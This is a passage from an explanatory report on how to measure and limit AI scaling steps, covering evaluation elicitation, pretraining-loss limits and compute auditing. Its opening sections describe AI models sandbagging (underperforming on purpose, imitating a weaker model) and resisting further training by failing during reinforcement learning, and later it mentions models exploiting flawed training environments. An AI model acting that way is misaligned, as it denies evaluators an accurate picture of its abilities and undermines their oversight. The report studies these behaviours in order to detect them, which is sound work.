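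Evaluators can also ask a model the same questions with and without giving it a reason to score low. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this by adding a note that high scorers will lose some of their abilities. The comparison shows whether the model responds to the note, but if the model deliberately scores low in both versions, it doesn't show the model's full ability.

A model that chooses to sandbag may also resist further training. Taylor and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The model could do well only on tasks that look like training, or it could fail so consistently during reinforcement learning that there are no good answers to reward. Their experiments didn't test either possibility.

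A developer that benefits from a low score may notice signs of sandbagging and decide not to investigate. Training can also cause sandbagging by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only teaches the model not to show it.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A high score on a clean test shows that the model can do the tasks. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator used poor settings or that the model was sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. By that definition, one success can show that the model has the ability, but no number of failures can rule it out, because someone might still find a better prompt.

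The difference can be large. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A weak model passes a clean test 1% of the time, while a strong one fails 30% of the time because of poor testing or sandbagging.

| Result | Probability that the model is strong |
|---|---|
| Pass | 99% |
| Fail | 23% |
| Fail, after better testing cuts a strong model's failure rate to 5% | 5% |

A failed test is therefore only as convincing as the effort behind it.

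Measuring a scaling step takes two such measurements, one of the baseline model and one of the new model. Both models may be stronger than their scores, so the difference between the scores could be too small or too large. An evaluator can put an upper limit on the step by making a cautious estimate of the highest score the new model could reach, then subtracting the baseline's score on a clean test. If the baseline has scored 60% and the new model could plausibly reach 80%, the step is at most 20 points. A developer that thinks this limit is too high can show that the baseline is better than its score, which gives it a reason to test the old model thoroughly. To lower the estimate for the new model, it would have to let evaluators test that model thoroughly too.

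### METR's guidelines and access to the weights

In 2024, METR published guidelines for getting a model to perform as well as it can on tests. Evaluators first improve the model on practice tasks, with at least basic fine-tuning and the best available tools. They then run the real test and sort the failures. Refusals, formatting errors and giving up early are "spurious" failures, which evaluators must fix or count as successes. Failures with no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, remain failures. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and 15 of the failures are spurious, its score could rise to 65.

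These rules would prevent much of the weak testing described above. They also require a written explanation for every failure, which lets an outsider check the work. If the score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as a sign of gaming. Before finishing, evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve it.

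But Cedar would probably have passed the review of failures, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model rather than spurious failures. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which could expose this weakness in advance. When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation under them, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

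The guidelines also depend on access that outside evaluators often lack. The weights, a model's parameters, are usually a company's most valuable secret, and the methods above require different degrees of access to them:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | Vary the settings, tools and prompts | Can miss a model that imitates a weaker one |
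| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Train on examples from the test | The developer could interfere |
| Permission to change weights without seeing them | Add noise | Unreliable against trained-in sandbagging |
| Full access to weights and activations | Use probes and edit activations as well | Needs expertise and strict security |

Le and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that tests based on prompts give a lower bound on a model's ability, while tests that alter the model give a more cautious, upper-bound estimate. "Upper bound" is too strong, because further training and edits to activations can both fail to bring out an ability the model has. Still, if tests that alter the model don't find an ability, that is much better evidence that it is absent than a negative result from prompts alone.

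The results so far suggest that enforcing a limit requires, at minimum, fine-tuning access to both the baseline and the new model. Developers can provide this access without handing over the weights. To reduce the chance of interference, evaluators could run the training themselves on a secure computer at the developer's offices. They would also need enough time, since the blue team missed Oak in the second phase because it didn't have enough.

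## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss and the replies to it

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmark scores. An evaluator doesn't have to choose tools, thinking time or a number of attempts, because the model only has to predict existing text. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed limits based on them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his company's loss curve and three objections.

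### From probabilities to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives the correct words these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

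The loss is the average of the last column, 1.77. Perplexity is e^1.77, or about 5.9, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 would have a loss of 1.54.

OpenAI's losses are much lower, partly because it measures them on code, which is more repetitive than ordinary prose. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct next token, so a small change in loss can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

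### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki regards pretraining as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because predictable text takes less space to store. At a loss of 0.99, a perfect compression program using the model's predictions would need about 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 it would need about 1.10. In his view, most other AI techniques only use the intelligence that pretraining creates.

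In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he concluded that better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. He expected more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't know what they would be and warned that developers might not be testing for them. He also expected models to become better at recognizing tests and harder to audit.

As a remedy, he proposed a series of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior.

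The limits would be fixed levels of loss, but the gap between each limit and the next would also define a scaling step. If the first limit were 0.76 and the second 0.70, developers could reduce loss by 0.06 and would then have to stop until they met the next milestone. A developer that wanted to continue training would benefit if its loss appeared higher than it was.

Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, list four difficulties that Pachocki conceded:

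- **Comparison:** losses from different companies are hard to compare.
- **Practical meaning:** a loss doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can do.
- **Later training:** loss misses improvements made outside pretraining.
- **Unknown floor:** some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

The unknown floor affects how to measure a step. The curve used earlier to illustrate effective compute, loss = 0.60 + 0.30 × C^(−0.15), has a floor of 0.60. On that curve, equal falls in loss require very different increases in effective compute:

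| Fall in loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.88 | 1.6-fold |
| 0.80 to 0.78 | 2.0-fold |
| 0.72 to 0.70 | 3.4-fold |

A rule that allowed a fall of 0.02 per step would therefore allow larger and larger steps in effective compute. Regulators could shrink the allowance as loss approached the floor, but they would first have to estimate the floor. A developer would have an incentive to argue that the floor was very low, because a given fall would then look like a smaller share of the remaining distance. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 covers 55% of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.65, but only 38% if it is 0.60.

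### The sudden acceleration in 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. A rule requiring a full test after every fall of 0.02 would have led to a test about every 11 months before the change and about every seven weeks after it.

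The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this concern in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, and considers it possible but doubtful. OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out text. This matters less when comparing models than when measuring any one model's loss, because all the models are tested on the same text and much of the sampling error cancels out.

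An unusual choice of test text could be a bigger problem. OpenAI's internal code presumably has its own style and conventions. If recent models trained on more code that resembles it, their losses would fall faster on the internal code than on other text, and the recent steps would look too large. OpenAI kept the test text out of training, but it could still have trained on similar code.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, offers a different explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research in a model called Spud, from about March 2026. The company could next have used its accumulated computing power for several larger runs. On this account, the fall in loss is real but the new rate may not last. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

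The cause matters more for forecasting than for a limit on step size. If two years of progress happen in a few months, evaluators still have to test a much stronger model, even if the next one takes longer.

### What loss misses after pretraining

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage lists the losses he cited for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

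| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is 14 times as large as the step from GPT-4o to o3 when measured by loss, but less than half as large when measured by the index.

A limit on loss could therefore stop the wrong model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that it would block GPT-4.5 before o3. With a limit of 0.89, for example, OpenAI could train o3 but not GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

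These examples were chosen to show cases where loss is a poor measure of ability. If o3 uses GPT-4o's pretraining, no measurement taken before post-training could distinguish them well. When pretraining itself improves, loss can fall as ability rises. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss and a much higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Raschka is also struck by how well loss still tracks models' apparent performance in real use.

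However, Pachocki's claim that compression is the main source of new abilities fits 2026 better than it fits 2023 to late 2025. The nearly flat stretch of OpenAI's curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 weakens the claim, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

### Formatting and training choices

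Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. According to 凤凰网, he thinks avoiding a limit this way would cost almost nothing. The training method and the test format can both change the measured loss.

For example, programmers indent code with spaces, which are often easy to predict. Suppose a model's average loss on a 1,000-token test is 0.80, for a total loss of 800, and 200 of the tokens are indentation on which it has almost no loss. Removing the indentation leaves a total of about 800 over 800 tokens, so the average rises to about 1.00. This assumes that the model predicts the remaining tokens equally well without the indentation.

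The amount of preceding text also affects a model's loss. A model can predict the next line of a program more easily if it has seen the whole file than if it has seen only the last few lines. A developer could show the baseline model the whole file and the new model only a short extract. An evaluator can prevent both tricks by giving the two models the same text in the same format.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models that combined designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

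These models were tiny by current standards, but the result complicates a limit on loss. If most progress comes from data, successive models will differ in their training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. A developer could exploit this by moving much of its code data from pretraining to post-training. The pretrained model would then have a higher loss on code, even if the finished model could program just as well.

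### The pressure toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is about safety rather than measurement. If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he wrote, as The Rupture Brief reports.

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get high scores in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. More training of this kind would create more opportunities for such flaws.

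This objection is strongest against a limit that uses loss alone. Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, but didn't specify them in the passage on common limits. Kaplan suggested three: a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall ability would remove much of the advantage of shifting from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

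Larsen and colleagues also worry that post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That system could then probably help build more capable ones without any further fall in pretraining loss. They treat this as a reason to add other limits, not to reject a limit on loss.

### Converting loss per token to loss per character

Models use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. A larger vocabulary usually includes longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer tokens.

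To compare two models fairly, an evaluator can convert loss per token to loss per character:

loss per character = loss per token × tokens ÷ characters

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters of code. Company A's tokenizer splits them into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Company B's tokenizer splits them into 320 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.65 per token.

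1. Company A's total loss is 0.80 × 250 = 200, or 0.200 per character.
2. Company B's total loss is 0.65 × 320 = 208, or 0.208 per character.

Company B's model has a much lower loss per token but predicts the text slightly worse overall. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Company B and let Company A continue. Anthropic would be in Company B's position, as Davidmanheim warned.

The same conversion reveals a step that a new tokenizer would hide. Suppose Company A's next model predicts the same code better:

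| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 250 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| New model with the old tokenizer | 250 | 0.72 | 0.180 |
| New model with a longer-token tokenizer | 225 | 0.80 | 0.180 |

The longer tokens hide the whole step in loss per token, but not in loss per character.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.859 per old token. The tokenizer change would have hidden a fall of 0.045, about two years of progress at the earlier rate METR estimated. METR's method would also have understated that earlier rate and overstated the acceleration.

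OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard. The arithmetic is easy, but a rule has to require the adjustment. Davidmanheim objected that companies at a disadvantage shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Loss per character still isn't comparable if companies test on different text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so Kaplan cautioned that outsiders could compare only the slopes of the two curves, not their levels. Even the slopes depend on the tokenizer if loss is measured per token. If both models in the example reduced their total loss by 20, Company A's loss would fall by 0.080 per token and Company B's by 0.063.

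Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test for every company. The body would need to keep the text secret so that it doesn't end up in training data.

### A model that never writes the letter Z

A secret test and a correction for tokenizers wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately raising a model's loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. If the model gives a token containing Z a probability of zero, its loss on that token is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, and one such token in the test makes the average loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since it could do most tasks without that letter.

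An auditor would notice an infinite loss, so a more careful developer could aim for a believable number. Suppose the baseline's loss is 0.90 and the new model's true loss is 0.80. To hide the whole step, the developer has to add 0.10 to the new model's average loss. If it changes the probabilities of only 1% of the tokens, it has to raise the loss on each by 10, which means dividing their probabilities by about 22,000. If it changes the probabilities of 10% of the tokens, it only has to divide them by about 2.7, which would be much harder to notice.

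The developer could also make every prediction less confident. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.90 and one alternative 0.10. Taking the square root of each and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.29, but the correct token is still the most likely, so a program that always chooses the most likely token would write the same text. An auditor could reverse this by trying different rescalings and using the one with the lowest loss.

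To catch less obvious methods, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training algorithms and inspect the data. The auditors could also give both models extra training to bring out hidden abilities, as evaluators do when they suspect sandbagging.

Inspectors won't always be able to tell gaming from honest choices. A company might switch to multi-token prediction or to masked prediction, in which a model fills in gaps instead of always predicting the next token. Some training data might also worsen loss in a way that brief extra training can't reverse.

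Commenters on Davidmanheim's post disagreed about how serious this problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman thought a developer could easily raise loss with a trivial effect on the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that loss was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. A secret test would make this harder, but a developer could still make all of the model's predictions less confident.

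Someone independent would have to carry out these checks. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki didn't name anyone to judge whether companies were complying. Kaplan's reply included a role for evaluators working inside AI companies, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Why the AI Futures Project supports a limit anyway

Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit under which companies would not train models with lower losses for at least the next few months. They think AI companies are not ready for more capable models, partly because their security and methods for controlling AI are inadequate, and that any reasonable limit would therefore provide useful time.

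They expect that outsiders would usually notice egregious gaming, and that companies could then improve the standard. A loss limit is also more concrete than a promise to produce a convincing safety case. They acknowledge that the limit could distract from better rules, but think that agreeing on a first standard would probably make it easier to add more. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance.

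Their larger worry is progress that companies discover but don't use. During a pause in pretraining, researchers could keep finding better training methods through small experiments. If these methods became four times as efficient in a year, a company could take a fourfold step in effective compute when the limit ended, without using more raw compute. If it had also doubled its raw compute, the step would be eightfold.

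Loss measurements of full-size models would show no progress during that year, so a series of improvements would arrive as one large step. Such a step could also happen if a company broke the agreement or if another company stole its methods. To estimate the unused progress, an auditor would need to see the results of the small experiments.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore also like to limit research into better pretraining methods. They don't consider unused progress a decisive objection, because almost every way of slowing AI creates something similar. For example, companies that moved computing power away from developing more capable models could later move it back. A temporary limit is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considered the problem more serious and preferred limits on compute,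 or compulsory delays before companies use new models.

### Loss compared with compute and benchmarks

A pretraining step is harder to understate through accounting when it is measured by loss than when it is measured in FLOP. A developer can leave a teacher model, synthetic data or failed experiments out of its compute total, but if that work makes the new model better at predicting text, the model's loss should still fall. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who thought loss was a much better measure than compute alone, because much recent progress has come from efficiency gains.

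A FLOP count has the advantage that a developer can't lower it by making the model's predictions worse. It can also include post-training, which pretraining loss leaves out, although a small amount of post-training compute can produce a large gain.

Unlike benchmarks, loss has no small set of answers to memorize, and it still distinguishes models that get almost every question right on older tests. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore use it to plan a run that stops before a limit, whereas benchmark scores are often uninformative until after post-training.

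But customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer might lose no sales by reporting a worse one. Outsiders also can't calculate the loss from an ordinary chat service, because it doesn't provide the probability of every token and usually runs the model after post-training. They would need access to the pretrained versions of both models and permission to run the same secret text through them. Even then, they would have to test the finished models to measure any gain from post-training.

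## Checking a developer's figures with full compute records and capability comparisons

When a developer reports compute for a single model, it can choose which work to count toward that model. A record of all the company's computing would remove most of that choice. Outsiders who can't see such a record can still check whether a model's declared compute is consistent with its capabilities.

### Logging every GPU-hour

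Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies account for all the compute they use. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs the GPU-hours of every job, along with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the data and any further jobs they started. When a model answers requests, the log shows which model it was, how many tokens it processed and whether its answers feed into training.
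2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.
3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate.
4. An independent auditor verifies the published figures.

The proposal aims to slow AI progress by moving compute from capabilities work to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In one example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. In a blog post introducing it, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

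The log would help measure scaling steps even without a cap, because nobody would have to decide which model a job belongs to. Suppose a developer distills a large teacher into a student. The pretraining figures below are close to those for Llama 4 Scout and Behemoth, and the others are invented.

| Work since the last full test | GPU-hours | In the student's count | In the company's log |
|---|---|---|---|
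| Pretraining the student | 5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training the student | 5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 37 million | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 3 million | No | Yes |
| Experiments and failed runs | 30 million | No | Yes |
| Total | 80 million | 10 million | 80 million |

The student's count covers only an eighth of the work. If the developer moved another 3 million GPU-hours from the student's pretraining to synthetic data, the student's count would fall from 10 million to 7 million, but the company's total would stay at 80 million. Splitting the training into ten updates or across three data centers wouldn't change the total either, as long as the log covers every site.

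Like any broad count of compute, the total from a developer's full records can overstate a scaling step by including fruitless experiments and work for other models. It also does not capture gains in training efficiency.

Publishing only the percentage of compute that goes to each kind of work would not be enough to enforce a limit on scaling steps. A company that doubles its compute can do twice as much capabilities work while still reporting a 20% share for it. An auditor would need the number of GPU-hours.

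GPU-hours on different chips also need a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose a company switches to chips that are 2.5 times as fast and uses them for the same number of hours. Its compute has risen 2.5-fold, but if it converts the hours with a ratio of 2, it reports only a twofold rise. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could notice the understatement.

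### Hidden compute and misclassified research

Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must check that the compute they can see matches the claimed split, and that there is no other compute they can't see. If either check fails, the scaling step looks smaller than it is.

Dean and Larsen think a determined company could get around their basic method. They worry most about compute outside the company and about capabilities research classified as something else. Either could happen without anyone explicitly lying.

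Even an honest company may find it hard to decide which outside compute to count as its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes it as debatable whether that compute should count as the developer's. A good reason to leave it out is that the developer may not control those chips and so may be unable to use them for research. But a company could also use another company's model for its research, as Lifland points out, and its own log would not include the compute that model used.

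Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state that the company isn't using outside compute or misclassifying research. They want companies to publish the reports where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. The penalties would give executives a reason to check their own company's figures, though employees could still hide something from them.

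Research is difficult to classify because the same work can serve both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to find faults in its own code as a safety measure might also make it a better programmer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves room for safety research and for customers to use the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

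Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe a random sample of the projects that the company did not classify as capabilities work. They suggest 30 projects, chosen in proportion to compute. If a fraction f of that compute is misclassified, the chance that at least one misclassified project appears in the sample is:

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

With 10% misclassified, the chance is 96%. With 2%, it is 45% for a single report and 97% over six reports, or about three months. This assumes the descriptions are honest and a reader would recognize the misclassified project.

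Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The system is only a proposal, so this error rate has not been measured. Its effect on a limit depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities work could be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much as it reports. That error is substantial, but much smaller than the error from leaving out a teacher such as Behemoth, which probably took 13 times as much pretraining compute as Scout.

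### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports two of the estimates, that from July 13 to 20 safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12%.

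Anthropic's 6% for safety work is a share of research compute, whereas Dean and Larsen would report shares of all compute. It is unrelated to their 6% error. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%. Other research is therefore 4 ÷ 68, or about 6%, of research compute, close to Anthropic's figure for safety. But Anthropic may classify research differently. Dean and Larsen would count safety research that also makes models more capable as capabilities work, which could lower the safety share.

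IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If safety research gets a small share of a company's compute, that therefore doesn't prove the company puts little effort into safety.

The figures are more useful for showing what a company can measure than for measuring a scaling step. A single week could fall between two large training runs, and shares of compute don't show whether the total is growing. A developer that wanted to look slow could also choose a quiet week. Reports covering every two-week period would prevent that selection.

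A company that wanted AI's role in its research to look small could also choose the unit that gives the lower figure. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, more than twice the share of compute that AI-driven research used in July. These figures don't conflict, because they cover different months and measure different things.

To produce the 26% estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was. Dean and Larsen would also use AI to help classify jobs, since a large company runs too many for people to review. An auditor should check a sample of the ratings by hand, especially when the company's own model produced them.

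### Two estimates of the same training run

Auditors can also check the compute count for a single run by estimating it both from the hardware and from the model's parameters and tokens, as with DeepSeek-V3. Erben and colleagues discuss using agreement between the two estimates to verify a developer's declaration.

The methods are linked by utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Epoch AI uses this relationship to convert FLOP into GPU-hours and then into dollars. An auditor could rearrange it:

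utilization = declared FLOP ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × top speed per second)

Suppose a developer declares 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the model's parameters and tokens. Its records show 56 million chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Those chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the declared figure implies a utilization of only 10%. If similar runs reach 40%, the true count may be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor should ask the developer to explain the low utilization.

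The developer could hide a smaller, twofold understatement by claiming that its software was slow. If it declared 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the implied utilization would be 20%, close to DeepSeek-V3's figure of about 23%, which Epoch AI found plausible.

The check is also much weaker if both numbers come from the developer, which could lower them together. A cloud company's records could give the auditor an independent figure. If a developer never declares a training run, the auditor has no figure to check. Erben and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which could help find undeclared runs.

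### How a capability index is fitted

Comparing compute with ability requires a single measure of ability, such as a capability index. In the simplest version of item response theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose three models have these results:

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
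|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 18% |
| Y | 88% | 62% |
| Z | Not tested | 82% |

1. The scale has no natural zero, so set model X's ability at 0. Its score of 50% on benchmark A means that A's difficulty is also 0.
2. Y's score of 88% on A equals log-odds of about 2, so Y's ability is 2.
3. X's score of 18% on benchmark B equals log-odds of about −1.5, so B's difficulty is 1.5. Y should then score 62% on B, which it did.
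4. Z's score of 82% on B equals log-odds of about 1.5, so Z's ability is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, although nobody tested it on A.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together to make the differences between expected and actual scores as small as possible overall. A fuller version also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. The researchers then stretch and shift the scale to give convenient numbers, such as 130 or 150.

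Z's place on the scale depends entirely on its benchmark B score. If the developer tested Z badly and it scored 73% instead of 82%, its estimated ability would be 2.5, and the step from Y to Z would be half as large. Using more benchmarks would reduce the effect of one low score, but it wouldn't help if the developer tested Z badly on all of them.

### Comparing ability with declared compute

An auditor can then fit a line to models whose compute is reliably known, to predict the index from compute and release date. The date matters because training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability a year later.

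Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the index. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency then adds about 7.8 points a year. A developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a new model, for which the trend line predicts a score of 140, but the model scores 146. The extra 6 points correspond to 10^(6/10), or about four times as much compute. Either the developer used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or its methods are better than expected from the trend.

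If a developer understates its compute by a factor of k, its methods appear to be ahead of everyone else's by:

years ahead = ln k ÷ ln 6

For a fourfold understatement, this is 1.39 ÷ 1.79 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. A developer could plausibly claim to be nine months ahead, so the comparison may raise suspicion but can't prove that the count is false. The result also depends on how fast efficiency really grows:

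| Understatement | If efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 4-fold | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

A developer can explain away missing compute more easily when methods are improving faster. This check would therefore weaken as AI speeds up AI research, which is when a limit on scaling steps would matter most.

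A single growth rate is also a simplification. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An auditor who fitted the line to small models could therefore wrongly conclude that compute was missing from a large model's records.

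Uncertainty in the index adds to the problem. The range for Gemini 3 Pro's score was almost seven points wide. On the scale in the example, seven points correspond to a fivefold difference in compute, which is more than the understatement the auditor is looking for.

Llama 4 Maverick shows that the comparison can still point to compute missing from a developer's count. Maverick used about a sixteenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released a little over eight months earlier, and did about as well on MMLU and better on MATH. If better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year, they would account for a factor of about 3.5 over that period. The remaining factor of 4.7 would have made Maverick look about ten months ahead of the trend. An auditor who asked why would have learned about Behemoth, the teacher model that Maverick's own count left out. The comparison alone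 could not have distinguished the use of a teacher from an unusually good design, and two benchmarks are limited evidence of ability.

A developer could also lower both figures. If it understated its compute fourfold and arranged for the model to score 140 instead of 146, the model would fall exactly on the line. The comparison works only if the auditor has measured the model's ability properly.

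Following the same developer over time would help. A company with consistently better methods should be above the line by about the same amount for each model. If its baseline model was 1 point above and its new model is 7 points above, the change needs an explanation, even if the company has always been efficient. This check would not reveal a company that understated both models' compute by the same factor, but such an understatement wouldn't distort the measured step.

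### Outside estimates of Claude's compute

Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Kaplan. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms.

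backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated amount of hardware.
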